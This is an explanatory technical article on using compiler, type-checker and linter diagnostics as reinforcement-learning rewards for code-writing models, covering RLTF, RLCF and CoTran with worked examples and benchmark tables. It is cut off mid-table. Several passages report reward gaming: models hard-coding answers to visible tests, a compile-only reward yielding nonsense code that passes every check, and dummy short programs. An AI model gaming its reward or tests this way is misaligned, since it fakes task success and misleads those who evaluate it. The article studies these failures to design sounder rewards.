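# Compiler, type-checker and linter reports as rewards for code-writing models

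## What do compilers, type checkers and linters report, and how can a report become a reward?

Compilers, type checkers and linters examine a program's source code and report faults in it. A compiler translates the code into a form that a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker determines, without running the program, whether each operation applies to the right kind of value. A linter looks for suspicious patterns and breaches of style. In the 2020s researchers began using these tools to train code-writing language models through reinforcement learning. The model writes a program, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring programs become more likely.

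The reward for a code-writing model usually comes from unit tests, which run a program on a known input and compare its output with the expected one. Somebody has to write those tests, and a failed test does not show which line is wrong. A compiler's message takes almost no effort to obtain and often includes a line number, so it could in principle be used to reward or penalise only one part of a program. But a program can pass the compiler, type checker and linter and still compute the wrong thing.

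A *diagnostic* is a message in which a compiler, type checker, linter or interpreter (the program that runs Python code) reports a problem. *Static analysis* means examining a program without running it.

### One faulty program

Suppose a model must write a function that returns the mean of the scores that reach a pass mark, or 0 if none does. It writes this (the numbers on the left only count lines):

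```
 1  import math
 2
 3  def mean_passing(scores: list[int], mark: int) -> float:
 4      total = 0
 5      count = 0
 6      for score in scores
 7          if score > mark:
 8              total = total + score
 9              count = count + "1"
10      return total / count
```

The code has four faults and one harmless unused import. The missing colon on line 6 stops every tool, so the rows below the first apply to the code with the colon restored.

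| Tool | What it needs | What it reports | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's parser | the source text | `SyntaxError: expected ':'` | 6 |
| Type checker (mypy) | source text with type annotations | `Unsupported operand types for + ("int" and "str")` | 9 |
| Linter (Pylint) | the source text | an unused import, two missing docstrings | 1 and 3 |
| Interpreter | a run on some input | `TypeError` for scores 50 and 70 with mark 50; `ZeroDivisionError` for the single score 40 with mark 50 | 9; 10 |
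| Unit test | a run and the expected output | 70 where the test expects 60, after repairs to lines 6, 9 and 10 | none |

A parser checks only whether the text is syntactically valid Python. If it isn't, the parser reports a *compile error*, a diagnostic that stops a program from being built or, in Python, from being parsed. *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of the official Python tutorial, distinguishes these syntax errors from exceptions, which occur during execution, and adds that the parser does not always detect an error at the place that needs fixing.

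Type checkers check the same text for more kinds of errors. The wording in the table follows mypy's *Error codes enabled by default*, which lists dozens of such checks, including ones for wrong argument types, undefined names and functions that can end without returning a value. These checks depend on the annotations in line 3 (`list[int]`, `-> float`). According to mypy's *Getting started*, mypy does not check functions without annotations by default, so line 9 would have passed without a message if the model had left out the annotations.

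Linter messages vary far more in severity. *Messages*, from the documentation of the widely used Python linter Pylint, sorts them into fatal, error, warning, convention, refactor and information, and only the first two point to probable bugs or worse. Pylint also combines them into a rating out of ten. The default formula is 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactors + conventions) / statements, with a floor of zero. A nine-statement program with one warning and two convention messages gets about 6.7, even if it crashes as soon as any score it checks exceeds a threshold.

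The interpreter reports only what happens on the lines an input reaches. With a single score of 40, the condition on line 7 is false, so line 9 never runs and the program crashes one line later, when it divides by a count of zero. Both crashes are called exceptions in Python, but research on code models usually calls them *runtime errors*.

None of the four tools reports the fault on line 7. The comparison should be `>=` because the task requires scores that *reach* the mark. Using `>` breaks no language, type or style rule, and no input makes it crash. Detecting the fault requires knowing that the right answer for 50 and 70 is 60. The result is a *wrong answer*, meaning that the program runs to the end but fails a test, and the test doesn't identify the faulty line.

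### How a score changes the model

A language model writes a program one token at a time, a token being a word, a symbol or a fragment of one. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. Write *x* for the problem statement, *w*₁ to *w*_T for the tokens of the program, and *a*_t for a weight attached to token *t*. Most of the methods in this field minimise some version of the policy-gradient loss:

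$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \,\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}, x)$$

When a token's weight is positive, the loss falls as the token becomes more probable, so training raises its probability in that context. A negative weight makes training lower that probability, and a token with zero weight doesn't contribute to the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning is the special case in which a person wrote the program and every weight is 1.

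A reward on a correct token carries more information than a penalty on a wrong one. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so lowering one token's probability raises the others, mostly those that were already fairly likely. A penalty on the line break after `scores` in line 6 therefore makes a colon more likely there, but also other tokens the model might have written, whereas a reward on a correct colon raises only the colon's probability.

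The simplest choice is to give every token the reward *R* of the whole program. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, found that this made training unstable, so they subtracted a baseline, which is the reward of the program the model produces when it always picks the most probable token. The model can then learn from an imperfect program if it scores higher than the baseline. For example, if the baseline program does not compile (−1) and the sampled program compiles but fails a test (−0.3), the sampled program gets a weight of +0.7.

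The usual algorithm in the work of 2023 and 2024 is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the probabilities. PPO takes as its weight the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better things went than expected. A second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from each point in the program. As Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set it out for their system PPOCoder, the advantage of token *t* adds up the later changes in the critic's prediction, with a discount γ on distant ones:

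$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\,\delta_{t+1} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here *V*_t is the prediction just before token *t*, and *r*_t is the reward that arrives at that token. Apart from a small penalty at every token for drifting from the original model, *r*_t is zero until the program ends. If γ is 1 and that penalty is ignored, the sum equals the final reward minus *V*_t. Suppose the critic predicts +0.5 until the model writes the faulty line 9 and −0.6 from then on, and the program crashes and earns −0.6. Even with this good critic, every token from line 3 up to and including the mistake gets −1.1, and the tokens after it get about zero.

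### Outcome rewards and step rewards

An *outcome reward* is one score for the whole program. A *step reward* is a score for one part of it, such as a line or a token. The outcome reward that most of the early work shares comes from Le and colleagues, who set its four levels by judgement:

- +1 if the program passes all its unit tests
- −0.3 if it fails any test
- −0.6 if it stops with a runtime error
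- −1 if it has a compile error

On this scale, the example program would score −1 as written, −0.6 with the colon restored, −0.3 once lines 9 and 10 also no longer crash, and +1 only after `>` is changed to `>=`. Two of the four levels depend on a diagnostic, but neither uses its line number.

Papers often use "compiler feedback" misleadingly, for rewards that also depend on unit tests. *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase in its subtitle to mean the result of compiling a program and running its unit tests. In *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024), the section "Reinforcement Learning from Compiler Feedback" uses the four-level reward. Shojaee and colleagues define a "compiler signal" that equals the four-level reward when a problem has tests. When the problem has none, the signal is +1 if the program compiles and −1 if it doesn't. A survey passage in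 *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) refers to compiler feedback signals "from unit tests". Three of the four levels require running the program, and two of them depend on expected outputs, so a gain from "compiler feedback" is often a gain from tests.

Three benchmarks recur in the experiments. APPS has 10,000 problems from coding websites, split evenly between training and testing, at introductory, interview and competition level, with an average of about 21 unit tests each. MBPP has 974 short Python problems, most of them described in a sentence, with three tests each. The prompt includes those tests, which, Le and colleagues note, may occasionally lead the model to hard-code the answers. HumanEval has 164 Python functions that OpenAI researchers wrote by hand, each with a description and hidden tests. The standard measure on all three is *pass@k*, the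 share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all tests. It rises steeply with *k*. The best CodeRL system, which also used tests to repair its programs, scored 2.69% on APPS at pass@1 and 20.98% at pass@1000. Its model has 770 million parameters, and experiments at that scale typically gain a few tenths of a point at pass@1.

### Why one score teaches slowly

*Credit assignment* is the problem of deciding which parts of an output deserve the reward or the blame. A single score for a long program makes this hard. In the example, one missing character sets the reward at −1, and the loss pushes down the probability of every token in ten lines, including the correct function header and loop body. Over enough samples the error averages out, because the correct header also appears in programs that score well. Longer programs need more samples, and if the model never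 writes a passing solution, there are no good scores to offset the header's bad ones.

Le and colleagues compared ways of weighting tokens on APPS, always subtracting the baseline. Before this training, the model had a pass@1 of 2.00%. Training with identical weights for all tokens lowered it to 1.62%, and weights that decayed steadily from the first token to the last gave 1.64%. Their own method trained a critic to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and weighted each token by the probability the critic gave to the true outcome at that point. This raised pass@1 to 2.20%. The difference between 1.62% and 2.20% is about 29 of the 5,000 test problems, so the result is only suggestive.

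Outcome rewards can still work. When Dou and colleagues trained a newer model of 6.7 billion parameters with plain PPO and the four-level reward, its pass@1 on their cleaned version of APPS rose from 29.2% to 31.7%. The objection to a single score is that it discards information about where a program fails. The critic in CodeRL has to learn where programs tend to go wrong from thousands of examples, while a type checker directly reports the error on line 9 of the example.

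### Ways into the loss

Using a diagnostic means letting it set some of the weights *a*_t in the loss above. There are four main ways to do this.

- The whole program gets one score. Every token has the same reward behind it, as with the four levels or with PPOCoder's +1 and −1 for compiling. Pylint's mark out of ten could serve in the same fashion. This uses the existence of a diagnostic, or the number of them, and ignores their location.
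- The score depends on where the error lies. All tokens still share one reward, but its size varies with the reported line, so that a program whose first error comes on line 9 scores higher than one that already fails on line 6. The assumption is that the code before the first error is probably sound.
- A penalty falls on a span of tokens. The weight is negative from the start of the reported line to its end and zero everywhere else. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, do this for most kinds of Python error. For the `TypeError` in the example, the tokens of `count = count + "1"` would lose probability and the loop above them would not. This is a step reward proper, and it stands or falls with *localisation*, finding the place in the program where the mistake was made.
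- Some tokens drop out of the loss. Dou and colleagues set the weight to zero for code that no test ran, on the ground that it cannot have affected the reward. Such a filter is an *execution mask*. If the single score of 40 were the only test input, lines 8 and 9 would contribute nothing to training. The mask comes from a record of which lines ran, so it requires tests, though a diagnostic can have a similar effect: Liu and colleagues waive the line penalty for indentation errors and unclosed triple quotes, whose causes they consider too various to place.

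A method can combine these by adding their losses. RLTF, for example, applies its line penalty on top of the four-level reward, so tokens outside the faulty line are still penalized when the program fails.

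## How does RLTF penalise a single line, and what did that gain?

RLTF (Reinforcement Learning from Unit Test Feedback) keeps the four-level outcome reward and adds a penalty on the line given in the error message. Liu and colleagues at Tencent took the location directly from the message, whereas CodeRL and PPOCoder relied on a critic to locate the fault. They tested the method mainly on CodeT5, the 770-million-parameter model that CodeRL also used.

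### Training on fresh programs

CodeRL learns *offline*, from programs the model wrote before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the model, these programs resemble its current output less and less, and they contain none of the mistakes it has since started to make.

RLTF, like PPOCoder, works *online*. Two copies of the model share their weights. One writes programs for the training problems, and a harness runs each program on the problem's tests. The problem, program and feedback go into a buffer, which the other copy trains on. The buffer holds 6,400 items, and new ones replace the oldest. Training starts once the initial model has filled the buffer, and new programs come in every 50 steps. Half of the training steps use the buffer, and the other half use ordinary supervised learning on correct solutions.

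The training copy ran for about 24 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors, while three similar machines only generated programs. A segmentation fault (an illegal memory access that kills the process) in a generated program could hang the whole run, because Python's error handling cannot catch it. Liu and colleagues therefore ran every test in a separate process.

### Four terms in the loss

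The training loss is a plain sum:

$$L_{total} = L_{sl} + L_{coarse} + L_{fine} + L_{adaptive}$$

The supervised term *L*_sl is the usual fine-tuning loss on correct solutions, and it keeps training stable. The other three terms are policy-gradient losses that differ in their reward and in the tokens the reward covers.

The coarse term applies the four-level reward to every token. The adaptive term also covers every token, but its reward rises with the share of tests that the program passes:

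$$R_{adaptive} = -0.3 + 1.3 \times \frac{N_{pass}}{N_{pass}+N_{fail}}$$

On a problem with 21 tests, a program that passes none gets −0.3, one that passes 10 gets about 0.32, one that passes 20 gets about 0.94, and one that passes all gets 1. The coarse reward is −0.3 in the first three cases if the program doesn't crash, so it doesn't distinguish a program that passes 20 tests from one that passes none.

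Both terms subtract a baseline, the reward of the best program the model has so far written for the same problem. Taken literally, this means that once the model has solved a problem, the baseline stays at 1, so later correct programs get a weight of zero and programs that fail a test get −1.3 from the coarse term. From then on, only the supervised loss raises the probability of correct code for that problem.

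Only the fine term uses the line number. It has no baseline because Liu and colleagues found it hard to define one for a single line.

### Which errors count against a line

Not every error message points to a line that is worth penalising, so the Tencent team sorted Python's errors by hand into three classes.

| Where the penalty falls | Errors | Reason for the class |
|---|---|---|
| The reported line | syntax errors in a finished program; index, type, value, name, key, import, division-by-zero and end-of-input errors; any error not on the list | repairing that line would stop the error from coming back |
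| The whole program | exceeding the time limit; recursion that goes too deep; syntax errors in a program that ran into the length limit | the fault lies in the program as a whole, and no single line contains it |
| Nowhere | unclosed triple quotes; wrong indentation | too many possible causes to locate the mistake |

A time-out shows why the middle class is necessary. The clock stops the program at whichever line is running, which may be a correct line inside a loop that shouldn't be there. When a program hits the length limit, the reported line is just where the text was cut off.

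Ten of the 13 kinds of error on the list are runtime errors, which appear only when the program runs and some input reaches the faulty line. Python finds the other three (syntax errors, unclosed triple quotes and wrong indentation) when it parses the code, and the last two carry no penalty. The line penalty therefore depends on test inputs but not on expected outputs, whereas the coarse and adaptive terms need both. The line penalty doesn't apply to a program that runs to the end but prints the wrong answer.

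### The arithmetic of one penalty

The fine reward is 0 for errors in the ignored class and −0.3 for all others. Its loss covers only the tokens from the start *S* to the end *E* of the penalised span:

$$L_{fine} = -\alpha\,R_{fine}\sum_{t=S}^{E}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{T}{E-S}$$

*T* is the number of tokens in the program. α scales up the penalty as the line gets shorter, because the penalty on a short line would otherwise be tiny compared with terms summed over the whole program.

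With its colon restored, the faulty function from the previous section runs until line 9, `count = count + "1"`, and stops there with a `TypeError`. This error belongs to the line class. If the function has 60 tokens and line 9 has 10 of them, α is 60/10 = 6, and each token on the line gets a weight of 6 × (−0.3) = −1.8. These weights add up to −18. For an error in the whole-program class, α is 1 and each of the 60 tokens gets −0.3, which also adds up to −18. The line penalty therefore has the same total size, but all of it falls on one line.

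The coarse and adaptive terms also apply to every token, and their size depends on the baseline. Suppose the best earlier program for this problem ran without crashing and passed half of the tests, while the new one crashes on all of them, and a crash counts as a failed test. The coarse term is then −0.6 − (−0.3) = −0.3, and the adaptive term is −0.3 − 0.35 = −0.65. Each token on line 9 ends up with −2.75 and each token elsewhere with −0.95. A token on the faulty line is penalised almost three times as heavily, but the 50 tokens elsewhere still account for 63% of the total penalty.

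On problems where every attempt so far has crashed, the baseline equals the new program's reward, so the coarse and adaptive weights are both zero. The line penalty is then the only part of the reinforcement learning that changes the model. Such problems are probably common with a model as weak as CodeT5.

The penalty covers whole lines, so in `count = count + "1"` the nine harmless tokens get the same penalty as the faulty one. α also has no upper limit. In a 300-token program with an error on a five-token line, α is 60, which gives each token on that line a weight of −18. With a negative weight, the loss keeps falling as the token's probability approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the probability down. Only the supervised term and a small learning rate limit this.

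### What each term added on CodeT5

Liu and colleagues added the terms one at a time to see what each contributes, measuring pass@k on the 5,000 APPS test problems. All figures are percentages.

| Training signals | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss only | 1.30 | 3.39 | 4.68 | 10.51 | 17.80 |
| with the coarse term | 1.37 | 3.50 | 4.92 | 10.63 | 18.31 |
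| with the coarse and fine terms | 1.41 | 3.67 | 5.10 | 11.08 | 19.32 |
| with all three | 1.45 | 3.78 | 5.21 | 11.23 | 19.92 |

Each added term raises the score in every column. At pass@1, the line penalty adds only 0.04 points, or two problems out of 5,000, and all three terms together add seven or eight problems. The gain is much clearer when the model gets many attempts. At pass@1000, the line penalty raises the score from 18.31 to 19.32, or about 50 more problems, which is about twice what the coarse term adds there and 1.7 times what the adaptive term adds. The paper credits the line penalty with the largest boost of the three terms. That is true at pass@5, pass@100 and pass@1000, but the coarse term adds more at pass@1 and pass@10.

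Liu and colleagues report each figure once, without repeated runs or error bars. If they had drawn one program per problem, the standard error on a score of 1.4% would be about 0.17 points, four times the gain from the line penalty. Pass@1 is usually estimated by averaging over many programs per problem, which makes this error much smaller. Averaging doesn't remove the differences between training runs, though, because even runs with identical settings see different samples and produce different models. The paper doesn't show how large those differences are.

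Their test of penalty sizes gives a hint. They tried six values of the fine reward:

| Fine reward | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| pass@5 | 3.42 | 3.59 | 3.67 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.57 |
| pass@10 | 4.72 | 4.99 | 5.10 | 5.04 | 5.06 | 5.00 |

Every penalty tested beats no penalty, by 0.05 to 0.09 points at pass@1. Scores follow no trend between −0.1 and −0.5, so the size of the penalty hardly matters, and the chosen value of −0.3 is not clearly better than its neighbours. It isn't clear which other terms were active in this test. The coarse term was probably off, because the score with no penalty is 1.31, close to the 1.30 of the supervised loss alone. In that case the line penalty raises pass@1 by 0.09 without any outcome reward, which is the best evidence for it in the paper. If the coarse term was on,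 two runs with the same settings scored 1.37 and 1.31, a larger gap than the 0.04 points that the fine term added.

Online training and sampling temperature mattered at least as much as the two finer terms. With only the supervised and coarse terms, moving from offline to online training raised pass@1 from 1.29 to 1.37. Adding the two finer terms raised these scores to 1.34 offline and 1.45 online. Pass@1 also rose with the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens, from 1.34 at a temperature of 0.2 to 1.37 at 0.6 and 1.45 at 1.0.

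The ablation also does not show whether the improvement came from the penalty's location. Adding the fine term both increases the total penalty on programs with errors and places the increase on one line. The arithmetic above suggests that the right comparison is an extra −0.3 on every token of a program with an error. Another would be to apply the fine term to a randomly chosen line. The paper reports neither.

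### Against other systems, and on a larger model

RLTF as a whole did better than CodeRL and PPOCoder, the two systems it built on, though its margins on APPS depend on which figures are used for them. The Tencent team measured the public CodeRL model at 1.30% pass@1. The team did not have PPOCoder's code for APPS, and PPOCoder's published figures did not match those in the CodeRL paper, so it rescaled them in proportion to its own CodeRL results. This lowered PPOCoder's pass@1 from 1.74% to 1.32%. RLTF scored 1.45%, which is above the rescaled figure but below the original.

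RLTF's largest margin came on MBPP, where all three systems used CodeT5 without any training on that benchmark. RLTF solved 30.4% of the problems at pass@1, against 26.1% for PPOCoder and 25.7% for CodeRL. On a test set of 500, that is about 20 more problems than PPOCoder. The comparison covers whole systems, including the online buffer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the line penalty.

Liu and colleagues also trained CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. The full method raised its pass@1 from 1.64% to 2.04% and its pass@1000 from 21.44% to 23.96%. These gains are larger than those on CodeT5, and Liu and colleagues conclude that bigger models benefit more. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and both perform very poorly by later standards. About 98% of CodeGen's programs still failed after training. RLTF works best on such models because their programs crash often, and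 it removes crashes more readily than wrong answers.

The line penalty applies to fewer programs when the model is stronger. In *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026) classified the programs that a 6.7-billion-parameter model wrote during training. About 45% were correct, 35% ran but failed tests, 8% were classed as having errors, and the remaining 12% broke structural rules specific to their method. The main text counts both compile and runtime errors in the 8%, but the appendix mentions only programs that fail to parse or compile. If the main text is right, a line penalty like RLTF's would apply to at most about 8% of the programs.

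### The adaptive term under later scrutiny

The adaptive term adds as much to pass@1 as the line penalty does, which raises the question of whether partial credit for passed tests helps in general. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, using three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced an all-or-nothing reward with the share of tests passed and kept everything else the same. Most runs used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic. The model writes a group of 16 programs for each problem, and each program's weight is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group.

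Partial credit made learning faster at first, but the final scores were no better. At pass@1, models trained with partial credit and with the all-or-nothing reward scored within 0.3 points of each other in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, the all-or-nothing models scored higher, at 46.4% against 44.2%. At pass@16 they scored higher in all four comparisons, by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

Li and colleagues traced this to what partial credit rewards. One brute-force program, which multiplied all the numbers in a grid together and then divided, passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. It scored higher than a program with the right idea and a small bug. They then looked at 392 problems for which none of the 16 programs was correct. Training on the partial scores barely changed the probability of a known correct solution. In 225 of the 392, the update favoured a program with an unproductive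 approach over one that needed only a small repair, as judged by another language model.

CodeT5 produced no correct samples for most problems, so this finding casts doubt on the adaptive term's small gain. It doesn't refute the gain, because RLTF uses partial credit in addition to the four-level reward and the supervised loss.

### Reruns on a stronger model

Dou and colleagues reran RLTF as a baseline for their own system, StepCoder. They started from the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, which they also used for their plain PPO run, and trained on APPS+, their cleaned version of APPS. They describe the baseline as using online sampling and penalties at the reported error locations. Kumar and colleagues published another comparison in 2026 with the same model and training problems. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

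| Comparison by | Training | APPS+ | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dou and colleagues | none (starting model) | 29.2 | 78.0 | 64.2 |
| | plain PPO | 31.7 | 78.0 | 65.0 |
| | RLTF | 32.7 | 76.8 | 65.2 |
| Kumar and colleagues | none (starting model) | – | 78.6 | 65.4 |
| | plain PPO | – | 78.0 | 65.6 |
| | RLTF | – | 77.9 | 64.5 |

RLTF beat plain PPO by one point on APPS+, the kind of problem it trained on. If the test set has the same make-up as the validation set, with 1,840 problems, that is a gain of about 19 problems: ten introductory, seven interview-level and two competition-level. The standard error of a single score on that many problems is about 1.1 points, so the gain is suggestive at best. RLTF had no such advantage on the other benchmarks, where it solved two fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems than PPO and one more of the 500 problems in MBPP's usual test set.

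In the 2026 comparison, RLTF scored 0.7 and 0.9 points below its starting model on the two benchmarks. This result deserves less weight for several reasons. Kumar and colleagues report no repeated runs, and their bibliography credits RLTF to the wrong people. Their figures for StepCoder are identical to those Dou and colleagues published, although they state that they ran all baselines in one common setup. They also say RLTF does not identify where in a program the failure began, so their version may not have included the line penalty.

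A third set of numbers, from *FALCON* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), adds little. *FALCON* uses RLTF's adaptive formula in its own system and lists RLTF at 76.8% on HumanEval and 75.9% on MBPP. Its HumanEval figures for RLTF and PPOCoder both match those in the StepCoder comparison. However, the starting model scores 73.8% in *FALCON* and 78.0% in the StepCoder comparison, so RLTF's 76.8% is a gain in the first and a loss in the second. The paper doesn't make clear whether its RLTF numbers come from new training.

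None of these comparisons removes only the line penalty from RLTF, so the CodeT5 ablation is the only direct evidence of the penalty's effect. Researchers could repeat that ablation with several random seeds, because Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) released a trained CodeT5 model and their training code for CodeT5 and CodeGen.

Kumar and colleagues use a similar line penalty. For a program with a compile or runtime error, their method puts the program's entire GRPO weight on the reported span and, unlike RLTF, none on the other tokens. Compared with spreading the weight evenly, this multiplies the weight on each token in the span by *T* divided by the span's length, the same multiplier as RLTF's α. They did not measure the effect of this rule separately, but they did run the type of control missing from RLTF on programs that run and give a wrong answer. Putting the weight on the place where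 the program's behaviour first departed from a correct solution gave 82.1% on HumanEval, compared with 79.6% for a random executed part and 79.0% for spreading it evenly. In that setting, most of the gain came from finding the right place.

### What the hand-made table leaves out

Liu and colleagues name the error table as a limitation. They sorted Python's errors by hand, and another language would need its own list and a new judgement about which messages point to the right line. They propose automating the sorting. They also warn that the tests in existing benchmarks may not be varied enough, so a program that passes them may still be wrong.

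RLTF also suggests using finer signals from static analysers, but does not test this. A type checker would need no test input and could report several faulty lines in one pass. RLTF's formula can penalise only one span per program, so if one test input crashes the example on line 9 and another on line 10, it can penalise only one of those lines.

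## What can be learned from the position of the first error?

RLTF's line penalty depends on test inputs, but a Java compiler can check a program's names and types without them, and its messages give the locations of errors. Two methods from 2023, RLCF and CoTran, base a reward on the location of the first error. RLCF uses it to decide which tokens to penalize, and CoTran uses it to set the size of a single score for the whole program. Both rely on a reference solution, an existing program for the same task, instead of human-written tests.

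### Cutting a Java program at its first error

Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023) describe RLCF in *Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback*. The later version of the paper expands the name as Reinforcement Learning with Coordinated Feedback, which fits because the compiler supplies only part of the reward. RLCF trains a model after general pre-training and before fine-tuning for a particular task. It uses 75,000 Java programs that solve about 250 problems. In each example, the prompt is the code up to a random point in a method, the model writes the rest, and the original remainder is the reference.

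If a generated program doesn't compile, RLCF cuts it off at the first token that the compiler reports and puts a reward of −1 there. Most compilers can't process a program piece by piece, so the model writes the whole program before the cut. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote `sum += B[a[i]]` without declaring `B` or `a`. RLCF kept everything up to `B` and left the rest out of the training step, whether or not it was correct.

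Besides compile errors, the checks include diagnostics from ErrorProne, a static analyser for Java. RLCF also penalises unused variables at their declarations.

### How the penalty reaches earlier tokens

A compiler may report an error later than the mistake, as when a call to `append` fails because the program gave the variable the wrong type some lines earlier. RLCF assumes only that the mistake lies at or before the reported token and uses PPO to spread the penalty backwards. The weights come from generalised advantage estimation, a formula from robotics-style control problems that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) presented in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It adds a second discount, λ, to the sum in the first section:

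$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

RLCF sets γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.95, so a penalty shrinks by a factor of 0.9405 with each token it travels back. Suppose the critic has learned nothing yet and predicts zero everywhere. The reported token then gets a weight of −1, the token ten places earlier −0.54, and the token 50 places earlier −0.05. (These figures leave out the small penalty for drifting from the original model.)

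The cut matters because of this fading. If a 100-token program has its first error at token 40 and the −1 is given only at the end, token 40 gets −0.025, while the last ten tokens, which may be harmless, get between −0.58 and −1. With the cut, token 40 gets the full −1.

A trained critic can do better than fading. Suppose it predicts +0.2 until the program declares a variable with the wrong type and −0.7 from then on, and the compiler reports the error 20 tokens later. The declaration then gets about −0.9, and the tokens between it and the reported error get between 0 and −0.3. The tokens just before the declaration are also penalized, with about −0.5 ten tokens earlier. The compiler's report therefore only shows that the mistake is no later than the reported error. The critic has to learn from examples where the mistake is, as in CodeRL.

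### A second model as judge

A program that compiles can still have nothing to do with the task. Jain and colleagues point out that a model rewarded only for compiling could avoid every error by ending the program immediately. In their example, the task is to print "bust" if three integers add up to at least 22 and "win" otherwise. A model they trained on compiler feedback alone produced nonsense code that passed every static check.

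When a program passes the checks, RLCF therefore uses a second model, the discriminator. It builds on CodeBERT, a language model that turns code into a list of numbers, and gives a plausibility score to both the new program and the reference. The reward is the hyperbolic tangent of the difference between the two scores, so it lies between −1 and 1. A program that looks as plausible as the reference gets 0. Every program that passes the checks scores above −1, but an implausible one may come close to it.

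The discriminator learns to tell human-written code from the model's code, and the model earns a high reward when the discriminator takes its code for human-written. Solutions that differ from the reference can therefore still score well. In a task about right triangles, a program that read the sides one by one and compared the squares in a different order scored close to +1. A program with a chain of meaningless comparisons also compiled but scored below 0. The discriminator cannot replace the compiler, though, because after training with the discriminator alone, the model's programs resembled the reference but contained trivial errors.

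### Results on MBJP and MathQA

The main benchmark is MBJP, a Java counterpart of MBPP with 966 problems and three tests each. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned every model on part of it and tested on the rest. They describe the split as 80-20 "testing/fine-tuning", but the pass@100 scores are all multiples of 1/194, so the test set must be the smaller part, 194 problems. The table compares RLCF with other ways of using the same Java programs before that fine-tuning. The compile column gives the share of single samples that compile. All figures are percentages.

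| Training on the Java programs | CodeGen (350M) pass@1 | pass@100 | compile | CodeT5 (770M) pass@1 | pass@100 | compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.54 | 11.34 | 60.68 | 4.17 | 9.27 | 56.44 |
| ordinary supervised training | 5.20 | 11.34 | 66.18 | 4.68 | 11.85 | 59.90 |
| supervised, with a penalty on the reported token | 5.03 | 12.88 | 66.83 | 5.93 | 12.88 | 63.90 |
| reinforcement learning, +1 if it compiles and −1 if not | 3.62 | 9.28 | 72.39 | 4.15 | 12.88 | 61.65 |
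| RLCF, discriminator fixed | 5.04 | 13.91 | 70.02 | 6.60 | 16.49 | 63.62 |
| RLCF, discriminator updated during training | 5.08 | 13.40 | 71.82 | 6.32 | 16.49 | 62.68 |

The results with the yes/no compile reward support the argument for a second judge. On CodeGen, this reward produced the highest compile rate in the table but the lowest pass rates, below those of the model without any Java training. On CodeT5, it did not change pass@1.

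RLCF did best on CodeT5, which solved 32 of the 194 problems within 100 attempts, compared with 18 without the Java training. But RLCF begins with a round of supervised training on the Java programs, so supervised training alone is the fairer baseline, and with it CodeT5 solved 23. CodeGen solved 26 problems with RLCF and 22 with supervised training alone, which was slightly ahead at pass@1. The largest model, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, went from 14 problems solved to 21, but the paper reports no supervised baseline for it.

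These numbers don't isolate the effect of the cut at the first error, because RLCF also differs from the yes/no compile reward in its discriminator, extra static checks and learning algorithm. The supervised run that lowers only the probability of the reported token comes closest to testing the effect of location. Its compile rate on CodeT5 was 63.9%, slightly above RLCF's, but it solved fewer problems. Jain and colleagues also trained CodeT5 without the cut, giving the reward at the end of the full program, and it made substantially more compile errors per program during training. They report no pass rates for this version, so the effect of the cut on correctness remains unknown.

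In MathQA, a set of arithmetic word problems, the Java solutions are so simple that almost every program compiles. On 942 test problems, pass@1 rose from 18.2% to 18.8% for CodeGen, from 10.3% to 12.7% for CodeT5 and from 3.3% to 7.7% for GPT-2. Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that RLCF teaches more than how to avoid compile errors. They may be right, but the MathQA tables also lack the supervised baseline. GPT-2 gained the most, but it was originally trained on web text, not code, so any Java practice would probably have helped it.

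The models also did better on a Java version of HumanEval, without fine-tuning on it. At pass@100, CodeT5 went from 18 to 19 of 161 problems, CodeGen from 18 to 22 and GPT-2 from 12 to 22.

### A score that rises with the position of the error

CoTran translates whole programs between Java and Python. Jana, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *CoTran*, fine-tuned CodeT5-base, which has about 220 million parameters, on 55,179 pairs of programs from coding websites. Their compiler reward grades a failed translation by how far the compiler gets before the first error. Let *n* be the number of tokens in the translation, *m* the number in the reference and *p* the position of the first error:

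$$\text{score} = c \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n-m}{m/4}\right)^2\right), \qquad c = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the translation compiles} \\ \dfrac{p}{n+1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The exponential is a bell curve that equals 1 when the two programs have the same length and falls as their lengths differ more. Jana and colleagues added it to stop the model from writing a short dummy program, such as one that only prints a greeting. The table gives some cases for a reference of 100 tokens.

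| Translation | *c* | Length factor | Score |
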